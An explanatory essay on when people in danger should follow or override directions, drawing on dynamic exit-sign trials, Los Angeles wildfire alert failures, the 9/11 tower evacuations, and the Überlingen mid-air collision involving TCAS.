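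ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for the US West Coast, uses ground sensors to detect the first tremors and sends warnings to phones before the strong shaking arrives. There is no time for a person to check each warning. Scientists quoted by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin said the system sent a false alert after a sensor station in Nevada malfunctioned. Preliminary findings suggested that a faulty power system at the station contributed. The software should have discarded the bad data but did not.

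### Exit signs that change direction

Many people do not notice ordinary exit signs, and the signs keep pointing to an exit after fire has blocked it. From 2011 to 2014 the European Commission funded a project called GETAWAY to fix both problems. Edwin Galea's group at the University of Greenwich designed a sign that looks ordinary until the alarm sounds. Then a green arrow flashes if the exit is safe, or a red cross flashes over the sign if it is not.

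In a laboratory test, 77 percent of people noticed a flashing sign, and everyone who noticed it followed it, according to the GETAWAY project's final report. Only 38 percent had noticed an ordinary sign in nearly identical conditions.

The harder tests took place at Sant Cugat station near Barcelona. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Improved Active Dynamic Signage System*, Galea, Xie and colleagues describe five trials on a 38-metre platform with four exits, labelled A to D. About half the volunteers in the later trials had never used the station. The researchers assumed a fire beside Exit A and set the new signs to send everyone to Exit D, at the far end. The last column below counts only people who started nearer to another exit, because the rest would probably have used D anyway.

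| Trial | People | Signs | Recorded message | Went to Exit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 139 | Ordinary | Use your nearest exit | Almost none (99 percent used their nearest exit) |
| June 2013 | 152 | Cross at closed exits, arrow only at D | Use your nearest exit | 43 percent |
| 31 May 2014 | 171 | Cross and arrow on the same sign | Use your nearest exit | 49 percent |
| 1 June 2014 | 139 | Cross and arrow on the same sign | Leave immediately | 58 percent |
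| 1 June 2014 | 64, all at the far end from D | Cross and arrow on the same sign | Leave immediately | 66 percent |

The new signs clearly worked better than ordinary ones, but it is less certain how much changing the recording contributed. In each of the two trials that differed mainly in the message, 109 people had a closer exit than D. Of these, 53 followed the signs in the trial where the voice told them to use the nearest exit, and 63 did in the trial where it did not. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six, and probably more often because people on a platform copy one another.

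Even in the most successful trial, 22 volunteers, a third of the total, did not follow the signs. They all left by Exit A, beside the imagined fire. Real smoke might have turned them back, but the researchers used none. About a fifth of respondents said the signs that combined a cross with an arrow were confusing.

The project combined the signs with a computer that recommended an escape route. Cameras counted the people on the platform, and fire detectors reported heat and smoke. The computer used those readings to find the closest match in a library of fires simulated in advance. It then simulated the crowd's escape from that fire under several prepared evacuation plans. A formula ranked the plans by factors such as distance, time, and expected deaths and injuries. A human controller chose a plan from the ranking, and the signs changed to match. The published figures cover only the signs,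 so they do not show how well the computer ranked the plans.

Johnson (2005), in *Lessons from the Evacuation of the World Trade Centre*, reports that firefighters suggested running evacuation simulations during an emergency to anticipate how people would move through a damaged building. Johnson also warns that many simulations assume perfect knowledge, so everyone starts to leave at once even if some alarms have failed.

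Direction-changing signs have since reached the market. The British company Evaclite was giving price quotes for thousands of them by 2016, according to University Alliance's *transformative knowledge bringing the humble emergency exit sign into the 21st century* (2016). Advanced's *Dynamic Safety Signage Systems* advertises signs that adapt as an emergency changes. Neither source is evidence of how the signs perform in a fire.

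### AI in emergency call centres

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 percent of 911 centres were using, piloting or still evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work, such as transcribing calls, translating and answering non-emergency calls.

That matches how centres are using it. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call taker handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes a regional dispatch centre introducing AI in phases. New Orleans uses AI in its 911 operation only to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is free, as TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think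 AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) explains.

None of these systems is meant to tell someone in a burning building where to go. They could have helped indirectly in 2001 by giving operators more time, as some callers could not get through and others waited on hold. But operators would still have given the same stay-put advice unless someone had told them it had changed.

### How Los Angeles County sends an alert

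The best-documented recent failure of alerting technology happened in January 2025, when several simultaneous wildfires around Los Angeles killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings.

Los Angeles County (2025) described its evacuation alert system in a letter to Congress. A digital map from the software company Genasys divides the county and its cities into named evacuation zones. Commanders in the field decide which zones are in danger. When the county's emergency operations centre is open, its representative at the command post passes the zone names to the alert staff. The staff write a message, select the zones in a second Genasys program and send the message through a federal channel to the mobile networks, which deliver it to phones in the area.

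Before the county had zones, staff drew the target area on a map by hand, which was slow and prone to errors. The messages are text only and limited to 90 or 360 characters, so each one includes a link to a web page with a map. Federal rules gave phone companies until December 2026 to provide maps showing recipients where they are relative to the emergency.

### One lost outline, ten million people

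On 9 January 2025, at 3:56 p.m., county staff sent an evacuation warning about the Kenneth Fire, meant for a limited area in the San Fernando Valley. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that they coded it correctly. But the outline of the area never reached the federal channel, possibly because of a network disruption. The software did not warn staff that the outline was missing, so the alert went to the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents. The message was vague about location, so people far from the fire could not easily tell that it was not for them.

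The county cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Rep. Robert Garcia, 2025). Genasys could not reproduce the error, but it added a safeguard that warns staff before an alert goes to the entire county.

Some phones kept receiving old alerts over the following days. In a letter, the county said the cause was probably phone equipment coming back on after losing power. In a later report, Garcia attributed the problem to network overload, alerts that stayed active for a long time and messages without unique identifiers, and rejected downed cell towers as the cause.

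### Western Altadena

Two nights earlier, the alerts had come late for people who needed them. The Eaton Fire started in the mountains above Altadena on the evening of 7 January. According to LAist, all but one of its 19 deaths happened west of Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through the town. The timeline below combines Los Angeles County's summary of an outside review with Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026).

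| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:15 p.m. | The fire starts |
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds halt firefighting flights |
| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, including five Altadena zones east of Lake Avenue |
| 9:00 p.m. | Orders for two more zones immediately east of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Crews report by radio that the fire is moving west |
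| About 3:00 a.m. | Commanders' request for western zones reaches the alert staff |
| 3:25 a.m. | Orders go to 13 zones west of Lake Avenue |
| 5:13 a.m. | Satellite data show the main fire front one block west of Lake Avenue |

The order for western Altadena came two and a half hours after the first confirmed building fire there, and 67 minutes after commanders heard the fire was moving west. Commanders spent about 40 of those minutes choosing zones and passing on the request, and the alert staff took about 25 more to send the order. Alerts typically took 20 to 30 minutes to go out, according to FOX LA's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*. The county had only four people trained on the new Genasys software when the fires began, according to WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*.

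The reviews disagree about how to judge the timing of the orders. Citygate Associates, a consultancy that the county hired at its fire department's initiative, found "no failure" by commanders to request the orders sooner. It argued that commanders could not see the fire's movements in the canyons without aircraft, and that the orders went out before the main front crossed Lake Avenue. This is a fair account of what the commanders knew, but the main front is a poor test of whether the orders were timely because buildings in western Altadena were already burning.

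McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), also commissioned by the county, found a series of weaknesses, including contradictory policies on who could order an evacuation, but no single point of failure. Thomas Cova, an evacuation researcher quoted by FireRescue1, said this review never explained what had delayed the western alerts. A state-commissioned investigation by the Fire Safety Research Institute affirmed failures to plan, communicate and respond, according to MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026). Becker's *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds* (2026) reports that the investigation concluded the fires overwhelmed a system never designed for them. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) says the state auditor's December 2026 report cited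 delayed evacuation alerts. The state's attorney general has also opened an investigation, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

Fire department staff in the field remembered suggesting, in a phone call shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders should cover the foothills all the way west past Altadena. Commanders did not remember this. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) amended its account after Citygate found text messages, sent minutes after the call, that named only two zones, both to the east in Sierra Madre. The texts weaken the field staff's version but cannot show everything the two sides said on the phone, so it may never be clear whether the suggestion was made.

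### Would more automation have warned them sooner?

Software that predicts how a fire will spread would probably not have helped much in Altadena. According to Citygate Associates, these models work for vegetation but not for streets of houses, and they need regular observations of the real fire to stay accurate. FireGuard, a National Guard satellite program, produced heat maps every 15 to 45 minutes, but commanders did not have them that night. Those maps placed the main front two blocks east of Lake Avenue at 3:53 a.m., so a system that waited for the front to cross the avenue would have sent the evacuation order later than people did.

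A simpler rule, automatically warning the zones next to any area under an evacuation order, might have worked better. The county had no such policy in January 2025, although commanders sometimes issued these warnings. At 9:00 p.m. commanders ordered the zones immediately east of Lake Avenue to evacuate. The rule would have sent warnings across the avenue at the same time, more than six hours before the evacuation orders west of it, without anyone needing to know where the fire was. But it would also warn many people whom a fire never reaches, and they might take the next warning less seriously.

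Some Altadena residents were already inclined to stay. The phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media and made people west of Lake Avenue complacent, according to the county's summary.

### What a system would have needed to know in 2001

On 11 September, too, the people giving directions often could not see the danger. The table lists the facts that good guidance would have required. Most of the times in it come from the 9/11 Commission.

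| Fact | Who knew it, and when | Could a machine have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft had hit the North Tower | Callers to 911, within minutes; the deputy in the lobby, after about 10 minutes | Only with a camera outside or a link to callers |
| Which floors it had hit | People outside and television viewers; the fire chiefs in the lobby still did not know at 8:57 | Partly, from smoke detectors |
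| Both towers should be emptied | Fire chiefs, by 8:57; the Port Authority police commander, at 9:00 | Only if someone had written the rule beforehand |
| Helicopters could not land on the North Tower's roof | A police pilot, at 8:58; a police chief banned landings on both towers at 9:06 | It could have relayed the pilot's message |
| The South Tower's impact zone began at about floor 78 | A company security official, who told a fire crew in the first minutes of its operations there | Partly, from smoke detectors |
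| Stairwell A in the South Tower was passable | People walking down it, soon after 9:03; a fire chief at floor 78, shortly before the tower fell | Perhaps, with stairwell cameras that survived |
| The towers might fall | An engineer, whose warning reached the top fire chief at about 9:57 | No |
| A second aircraft was coming | Nobody directing the evacuation | No |

The facts that mattered most to the people inside were often already available. One chief in the North Tower's lobby told the Commission, "People watching on TV certainly had more knowledge" of the upper floors than the commanders did. Another said the commanders had received no reports from the police helicopters and could not know whether the stairwells were intact. A television in the lobby and a shared radio channel would have given them some of this information without any automation.

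A computer would also have needed a suitable rule for choosing a response to the facts. The Sant Cugat system chose among fires and plans that people had prepared in advance. The towers' emergency manual did not cover an aircraft impact, so a library of simulated fires made at the time would probably have left it out too. The sensor readings would have been confusing, because burning fuel had exploded out of the lift shafts on floors 77 and 22, in the lobby and underground. The computer might have matched them to several ordinary fires and recommended a phased evacuation, which would have left most people waiting in a tower that was going to fall.

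Software that followed the 2001 procedures would probably have made no announcement in the South Tower before 9:03, and neither would a deputy who followed them strictly.

### Would the equipment have survived?

In the North Tower, the crash probably cut off building-wide announcements and damaged the security software, which is why staff could not unlock the roof doors. Guidance that relied on the same cables would have failed too.

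The South Tower's equipment lasted better. It still carried the 9:20 announcement, and callers heard evacuation tones above and below the impact zone, so signs or loudspeakers on some upper floors might have kept working after the crash.

Phone alerts would not have depended on the buildings' wiring, but the present system did not exist in 2001. That system also targets areas on the ground, so it cannot send one message to floor 60 and another to floor 90. A sender would have to fit the instructions for both floors into 360 characters, such as "South Tower: go DOWN stairwell A. Do not go to the roof." The sender would also have needed to know that these instructions were correct before sending them.

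Smoke sensors might have made matters worse, because the people who escaped down Stairwell A walked through smoke. A system designed to steer people away from smoke could have marked their only way out with a red cross.

### Which deaths better guidance might have prevented

The table uses the federal investigators' estimates of where victims had been. The numbers for people below the impact zones are minimums.

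| Where they were | Deaths | Message that might have helped | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Tower, floor 92 and above | About 1,350 to 1,430 | None | No open stairwell |
| North Tower, below floor 92 | At least 107 | Leave now by the stairs | Some were trapped, injured or unable to walk |
| South Tower, floor 78 and above | About 619 | Before 9:03, leave; after 9:03, take Stairwell A | Little time, smoke, and many people killed at once by the impact |
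| South Tower, below floor 78 | At least 11 | Leave now by the stairs | Some may have been helping others |

No guidance could have saved the largest group of victims, who had no way out. Better directions might have saved some people below the impact zones, such as the group on floor 64.

The greatest opportunity was in the South Tower before the second aircraft hit. If a system had immediately told everyone about the fire chiefs' 8:57 decision to evacuate, people would have had about six minutes. At Galea and Blake's estimated descent speeds for that tower, someone who set off at once could have got below floor 78 from floor 89 at the slower speed, or from floor 95 at the faster one. But survivors from the upper floors had taken about four minutes on average to set off. With the same delay after the order, they would have had time to walk down only four or five floors.

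An earlier order would have helped far more. A rule to evacuate one tower after a major explosion in the other, like the neighbouring-zone rule that Los Angeles lacked, could have triggered an announcement almost immediately after 8:46. Even after a four-minute delay, people would have had about 12 minutes on the stairs, enough to walk down 25 floors at the slower of the two speeds. Such a rule could have been written without foreseeing a second aircraft. Its drawback is that it would also have sent thousands of people onto the stairs and into the streets after explosions that turned out to threaten only one building.

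After 9:03, directions to Stairwell A could have helped the people still alive on floors 88 and 89. At the slower speed, they would have had to leave by about 9:17 to get out before the tower fell, and relaying the route from people on the stairs would have taken much of that time.

### One message or many voices

Central guidance spreads good decisions and mistakes equally far. In Los Angeles, an evacuation warning was correct for one area, but the outline of that area was missing from the alert, so it went to millions of people it didn't apply to. The South Tower's loudspeakers carried the same risk on a smaller scale, because one person could reach the whole building. But people there could check the announcements against other sources, which gave them reasons to ignore the announcements when they were wrong.

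Conflicting instructions also do harm when the central message is right. At Sant Cugat, fewer people followed the signs when the recording told them to use the nearest exit, although the difference may have been due to chance. Ignoring a sign would save people if it were wrong, but would send some of them towards a fire if it were correct.

Automated systems can correct a message quickly, but not always quickly enough. Los Angeles County's cancellation stopped its false alert from reaching more phones, but people who had already received it waited about 20 minutes for an explanation. That is longer than people in the South Tower had before the second impact.

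Having a person approve each message reduces the risk only if that person can see the error. The Los Angeles staff had selected the right area, and nothing on their screens showed that the outline was missing. A check by someone with a separate source of information, such as a view of the fire, would be more useful, though it would take longer.

Nobody had planned the many sources of advice on 11 September as a safeguard either. The two South Tower callers who got opposite answers from the same police desk had no way to tell which answer was better informed.

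## When should a person in danger follow a direction, and when override it?

People who get a direction in an emergency usually can't see what the speaker sees, but they can often guess whether the speaker would have said something else if the danger were worse. That matters more than how confident or official the speaker sounds.

### A rule for one person

Suppose a person cares only about surviving. They should leave if staying is more likely to kill them than leaving is:

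leave if s > l

Here s is the chance that the person dies if they stay, and l is the chance that they die if they leave. Staying means waiting until they next have a reason to reconsider, because someone who waits five minutes can still leave if the way out remains open.

A direction can change either number. "Stay where you are" may mean that the fire is small, which lowers s, or that the stairs are full of smoke, which raises l. How much it should change s depends on how likely the speaker would be to say it in each situation:

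odds of danger after the direction = odds before × (chance of this direction if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if there is no danger)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the speaker would have given the same direction whether or not there was danger, the fraction equals one and the direction is no evidence about the danger.

The numbers in this example are invented. An office worker smells smoke and hears an announcement to stay. Of 10,000 fires like this one, 200 would kill anyone who stayed, so s starts at 2 percent. Fifty would kill anyone who left by the stairs, so l is 0.5 percent. Without any announcement, the worker should leave. The table shows how s changes with three different announcers.

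| Announcer | Says "stay" in the 200 deadly fires | Says "stay" in the 9,800 harmless fires | s after hearing "stay" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 20 times | 8,820 times | 0.2 percent | Stay |
| Partly informed | 100 times | 8,820 times | 1.1 percent | Leave |
| Uninformed | 180 times | 8,820 times | 2 percent | Leave |

If "stay" is the right advice in a harmless fire and wrong in a deadly one, the three announcers are right 90, 89 and 88 percent of the time. Even the uninformed announcer does well, because most fires are harmless. A fire service can therefore say truthfully that its stay-put advice is nearly always right, even though a caller may learn nothing from it about whether this fire is deadly.

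Nobody can do this calculation in a smoky corridor, but people can ask whether they would be given the same direction even if it were wrong. Likewise, a silent loudspeaker is reassuring only if it would have sounded in a real emergency, and in the North Tower the crash had probably cut it off.

Following a direction can also change the risks, whether or not the direction is evidence about them, as when firefighters are going to search the rooms where they told people to wait, or need one stairwell kept clear.

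### What "the building is secure" was worth

The South Tower's announcer told people that the trouble was in the North Tower and that their own building was secure. How useful this was depended on which danger the listener was worried about.

| Danger | Would the announcer have said the same if it were real? | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|
| A fire or explosion in the South Tower itself | Probably not | Good evidence, and correct |
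| Damage next door that made the whole complex unsafe | Probably, because nobody is known to have told him what the fire chiefs thought | Little |
| A second aircraft on its way | Yes | None |

The announcement was useful to people like Brian Clark, who had thought the explosion was upstairs. But it was not evidence about whether a second aircraft was coming. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody giving advice had such an attack in mind, so the announcement would have been the same either way.

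The people who left had no reason to expect the aircraft either. They could weigh the small risk of meeting falling debris if they left against the small risk of staying next to an enormous fire whose effects on their own building nobody had assessed. The route through the underground mall avoided most of the debris. Leaving seems the better choice for most people who could walk, because they would lose little more than a morning's work and would also be protected against dangers they had not thought of, but the difference was not large enough to make staying foolish.

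The choice was easier for people who had already reached the lobby. They had finished the hard part of leaving, so even a slight doubt about the tower's safety was reason enough to keep going. The few survivors who left because they remembered the 1993 bombing and feared another came closest to having the right reason, since the announcement that the building was secure was no evidence against a second bomb.

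### Good decisions and good outcomes

A decision to leave at 8:50 was good if it made sense given what the person knew then, whether or not they survived. Judging a decision by its outcome is called outcome bias, and the 9/11 Commission acknowledged the problem when it wrote of "the unfair perspective afforded by hindsight".

At 9:55 that morning, the commander of the rescue operation at the Pentagon ordered people out of the damaged area because part of it was about to collapse. It collapsed two minutes later, and no rescuer was hurt. At 10:15 the commander evacuated the command post because the FBI had passed on a warning that another hijacked aircraft was approaching. This was the first of three evacuations prompted by such reports, and no second aircraft hit the Pentagon. Both orders were sensible, but only the 9:55 order turned out to be necessary. People who obeyed it had no time to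 check it, but they had good reason to trust it because the command post had a clear view of the site.

The best-known person to override the South Tower announcements was Rick Rescorla, Morgan Stanley's vice president for corporate security. Insurance Journal reported in September 2002 that all but seven of the firm's 3,500 employees in the South Tower and 5 World Trade Center escaped, and that colleagues gave Rescorla all the credit. Seven deaths in 3,500 is one in 500, about the same as the rate for everyone who started below floor 78 of the South Tower, so the figure can't show how many lives the early evacuation saved. It probably mattered most to people on the firm's highest floors, which the magazine says the aircraft hit. Rescorla's decision was still a good one, because planning evacuations was part of the job and moving the firm's own staff unnecessarily would have done little harm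 compared with keeping them in a building that was in danger.

### What the rule for one person leaves out

The rule does not account for the other people on the stairs. In one of the computer models that Averill and colleagues used, every extra thousand people added about five minutes to the evacuation of a tower, or about a third of a second per person. Nobody would stay in danger to save others a third of a second. But if 10,000 people each make the reasonable choice to leave, they add about 50 minutes, nearly as long as the South Tower stood after it was hit.

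A person far from the fire who waits a few minutes gives people closer to it more time to escape. This is the best argument for obeying a direction to wait, even when the direction is no evidence about one's own safety. But it only holds if the people giving directions know who is in the most danger and intend to call the others down in time.

The rule also gives different results for people who can't walk down. For them l may be much higher, or leaving may be impossible without help, so an instruction to take the stairs is little use to them. Reaching the ground was not always enough either. The 9/11 Commission reported that by 9:35 the South Tower's lobby was overwhelmed by injured people who had got down but had difficulty going farther.

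Helpers weigh other people's lives as well as their own. Some Port Authority employees stayed on upper floors of the North Tower to help people who were trapped. Three plainclothes police officers climbing that tower telephoned their superiors, and a chief told them to leave. They refused and went on checking floors for people. After the South Tower fell, a fire chief prepared to search the hotel between the towers. He said he could never have thought of himself as a leader of men if he had walked away. These choices weren't mistakes, though they would be under a rule that counted only one's own chance of dying. But helpers still need accurate information about the risk, which many of the rescuers in the North Tower did not have.

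### Three views of who should do what

The 9/11 Commission wrote that civilians need to take responsibility for maximising their chances of survival, and that many people in the towers had not taken preparedness seriously. It wanted people to know where every stairwell in their workplace was and to have a flashlight within reach. This advice is about preparation and does not tell people to ignore directions. It is somewhat hard on occupants whose drills had taught them to wait for instructions and had not taken them into the stairwells.

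Researchers who study public warnings put more of the responsibility on whoever sends the message. Dennis Mileti was one of three outside experts hired for the federal evacuation study, according to NIST's *Inside the Towers on 9/11*. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) argue that whether people protect themselves depends on what a warning contains and how it reaches them. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reports that people almost always delay between receiving an alert and acting on it, partly because of milling, in which they look for more information and check with others. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* recommends consistent wording that makes clear how the threat affects the listener, what to do, and when the threat begins and ends.

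These researchers don't think officials need to soften the truth to prevent panic. *Strength of a City*, disaster researcher Kathleen Tierney's SSRC essay on the attack, describes an orderly evacuation that the evacuees largely started and managed themselves, with almost no panic.

The weakness of this approach is that a clear message makes people more likely to obey, whether or not it is right. "Building 2 is secure" was short and definite, and the speaker repeated it in a voice that Clark recognised. It had several features of a good warning, but the speaker didn't know enough to say that the building was secure.

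A sender who is unsure could say so and offer options. *An Experimental Study of Message Strategies for Mobile Alerts and Warnings* suggests this for risks whose place, timing and severity are unclear, using "choice-forward" language and links to more detail about how people could protect themselves. The South Tower's 9:02 announcement that people "may wish to start an orderly evacuation" resembled this, but the aircraft hit too soon afterwards for anyone to learn how it would have worked. A firm order is better when the sender has good reason to want everyone out, as the fire chiefs did by 8:57. A sender who knows as little as the deputy did at 8:49 would do better to state the options honestly.

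Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, generally hold that people should rely on a machine as much as its performance in that situation justifies. But someone in danger rarely knows how well the machine performs. Aviation has an unusually clear answer for one machine.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft without help from the ground. If two aircraft get too close, it sounds a warning and then a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilots such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the two computers coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

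Late on the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. The Tupolev had 69 people on board and the Boeing had two. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. This account comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

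| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend". The pilot starts down about two seconds later | TCAS: "climb". The crew is just starting to descend |
| 33 | | The copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command replies, "He is guiding us down" |
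| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear it | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other.

The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either source of guidance would have worked if both crews had followed it, but the aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

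The question "Would they be telling me this anyway?" distinguishes the two directions the Tupolev crew received. The "climb" advisory depended on where both aircraft were and was paired with a "descend" for the Boeing. The controller didn't know that TCAS had sent the Boeing down, so he would have told the Tupolev to descend whether or not the Boeing was descending. His instruction was good evidence that another aircraft was close, but not of what that aircraft was doing. The crew couldn't judge this for themselves either, because the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots in the dark. The BFU found that neither crew could have avoided the other by sight.

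The BFU blamed the Tupolev's crew only in part. The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he didn't know it was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to telephone him, but the lines were down. The crew's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, while other text prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The investigators thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

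TCAS had a weakness too. It could reverse an advisory when one crew did the opposite of what it was told, but only under certain conditions, such as a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. These conditions were not met while both aircraft were descending together, and the Boeing's pilots died even though they had followed all of its instructions.

### The rule that followed

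The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, had already addressed the question, but inconsistently. ICAO (2002) pointed out that it had told pilots, in its 1997 training objectives, to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instruction. But its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, which the BFU thought was incompatible with the system.

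Überlingen was the second serious case in 18 months. In January 2001 two large airliners had nearly collided over Japan, injuring passengers and crew, after a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory and a crew manoeuvred against the advisory. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) reports that the agency asked governments to take urgent action in August 2002 and approved stronger procedures in 2003. ICAO said pilots should follow the advisory because a controller who doesn't know about it may give a conflicting instruction, and because the advisories in the two aircraft complement each other, so a pilot who manoeuvres against one may fly into the other aircraft.

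The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the current British version, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict, so the pilot should receive no further conflicting instructions.

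The amended procedures from ICAO (2003) make narrow exceptions for warnings about stalling, wind shear and the ground, which take priority over the advisory. The procedures also include an unusual caution against relying on sight, because the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the advisory, particularly at night.

### What pilots actually do

Pilots often don't follow the rule exactly. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours and classified only 38 percent of advisories as followed. That figure understates compliance because it measures the response after eight seconds. A pilot in level flight is expected to take five seconds to react, and then needs about three more to reach the required rate of climb, for a total of just over eight seconds. Compliance was markedly higher at 12 seconds, but almost a third of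 advisories were still not flown correctly.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), the fuller report, examined 1,176 advisories and added a second method of assessment that allows for reaction time. It still found that pilots flew a substantial number of them incorrectly. Aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when pilots complied than when they did not, which supports the rule to comply. The study could not explain why some pilots didn't.

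Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested ways to improve pilots' compliance with collision-avoidance advisories. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, but training helped. When the aircraft responded automatically, more runs had full compliance, but compliance was much worse for advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers one function that helps crews fly advisories correctly and another that reduces how many they get in congested airspace. As with fire alarms, pilots should also be more likely to believe advisories if fewer of them are unnecessary.

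Even a good automated system covers only some dangers. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, worked as designed, but it does not issue instructions to climb or descend at such low altitudes. The lack of an instruction to climb was therefore no evidence that the way was clear. The investigators found that a newer type of system could have alerted the crew 59 seconds before the collision.

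### From cockpits to buildings

TCAS is the strongest case for deferring to a machine because of features that building guidance mostly lacks. It measures the danger directly, addresses one narrow problem, and coordinates with the machine in the other aircraft. Pilots train with it, and the rules bar competing directions. Pilots also have less than a minute to respond, and the BFU noted that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

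A loudspeaker system that plays a recorded message has almost no information about current conditions in the building. Someone in an office can often look out of the window, telephone a colleague or open the stairwell door. They should defer more readily to a system that has sensors on their route than to one that gives everyone the same message. Their own senses can also mislead them. The smoke in Stairwell A of the South Tower was a real danger, but the stairwell still led out.

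Nobody seems to have made a well-known argument about AI guidance from the 2001 evacuation. Johnson's 2005 paper on the lessons of the evacuation comes close, but it is about computer simulations of crowds. The South Tower may be a poor reason to distrust machines, because the failed announcement came from a person. Its main fault was that the words would have been the same whatever was about to happen, which can be true of guidance from a person or a machine.

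### Better directions

People could judge a direction more easily if it came with a reason. Here is an invented alternative to the South Tower's announcement, using only what the deputy probably knew at 8:49:

"There has been an explosion in the North Tower. We have no reports of damage here, but the fire department has not checked this building. You may leave if you wish. If you do, wait in the lobby for directions before going outside. We will speak again at 8:55. If you hear nothing by then, leave."

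This version reveals that nobody had checked the building, which the word "secure" concealed.

The best evidence from 2001 that people act faster on an order when they know the reason for it comes from the rescuers in the North Tower. After the South Tower fell, fire chiefs ordered their crews out, but most of the orders did not mention the collapse. According to the 9/11 Commission, some firefighters left without hurrying and others sat resting. Several who survived believed that they and others would have moved faster if they had known. A police commander who had seen the collapse mentioned it when ordering police teams out. One team found this so hard to believe that it asked to hear it again, then started down. A fire chief on floor 35 who had also heard about the collapse went to each stairwell with a bullhorn, and many firefighters who had stayed until then began to leave.

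The comparison between police and firefighters is imperfect because the police had fewer teams and better radio contact. Some firefighters who knew the reason for the order also stayed to help people who couldn't walk. But the comparison is strong enough to justify adding a few words of explanation to an order.

Explaining a direction takes time that pilots don't have in a cockpit, so they have to learn the reasons for following TCAS before they fly. In the robot experiments by Nayyar and colleagues, a longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one, and a false reason also persuaded people. A reason is most useful when the listener can check it, as with "there is smoke in Stairwell B".

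A direction should also include a time, as PreventionWeb recommends for threats. Stay-put advice goes out of date, and at Grenfell it stayed in force for about an hour after the commanders should have withdrawn it. People told to "stay until 8:55" would reconsider at that time without anyone having to reach them again. Being told what to do if they heard nothing would also have helped the people in the North Tower who waited at their desks for announcements from a loudspeaker that no longer worked. With that instruction, a broken loudspeaker during a minor fire would send people down the stairs unnecessarily, but that is usually the less dangerous mistake if the stairs are clear.

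A condition is useful when it refers to something that the listener can see and that changes with the danger. "Leave if smoke enters your office" meets that test in an ordinary fire. The condition in the 9:02 announcement did not, because the South Tower was still undamaged.

Finally, the people reading scripts need a way to change them. After the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended developing automatic links that would tell controllers when a crew receives an advisory. Emergency operators need the same kind of link to fire commanders. An audible alarm in the Zurich control room sounded once, 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody heard it. The BFU recommended that such alarms continue until someone acknowledges them, and a commander's order to change the advice could work the same way.

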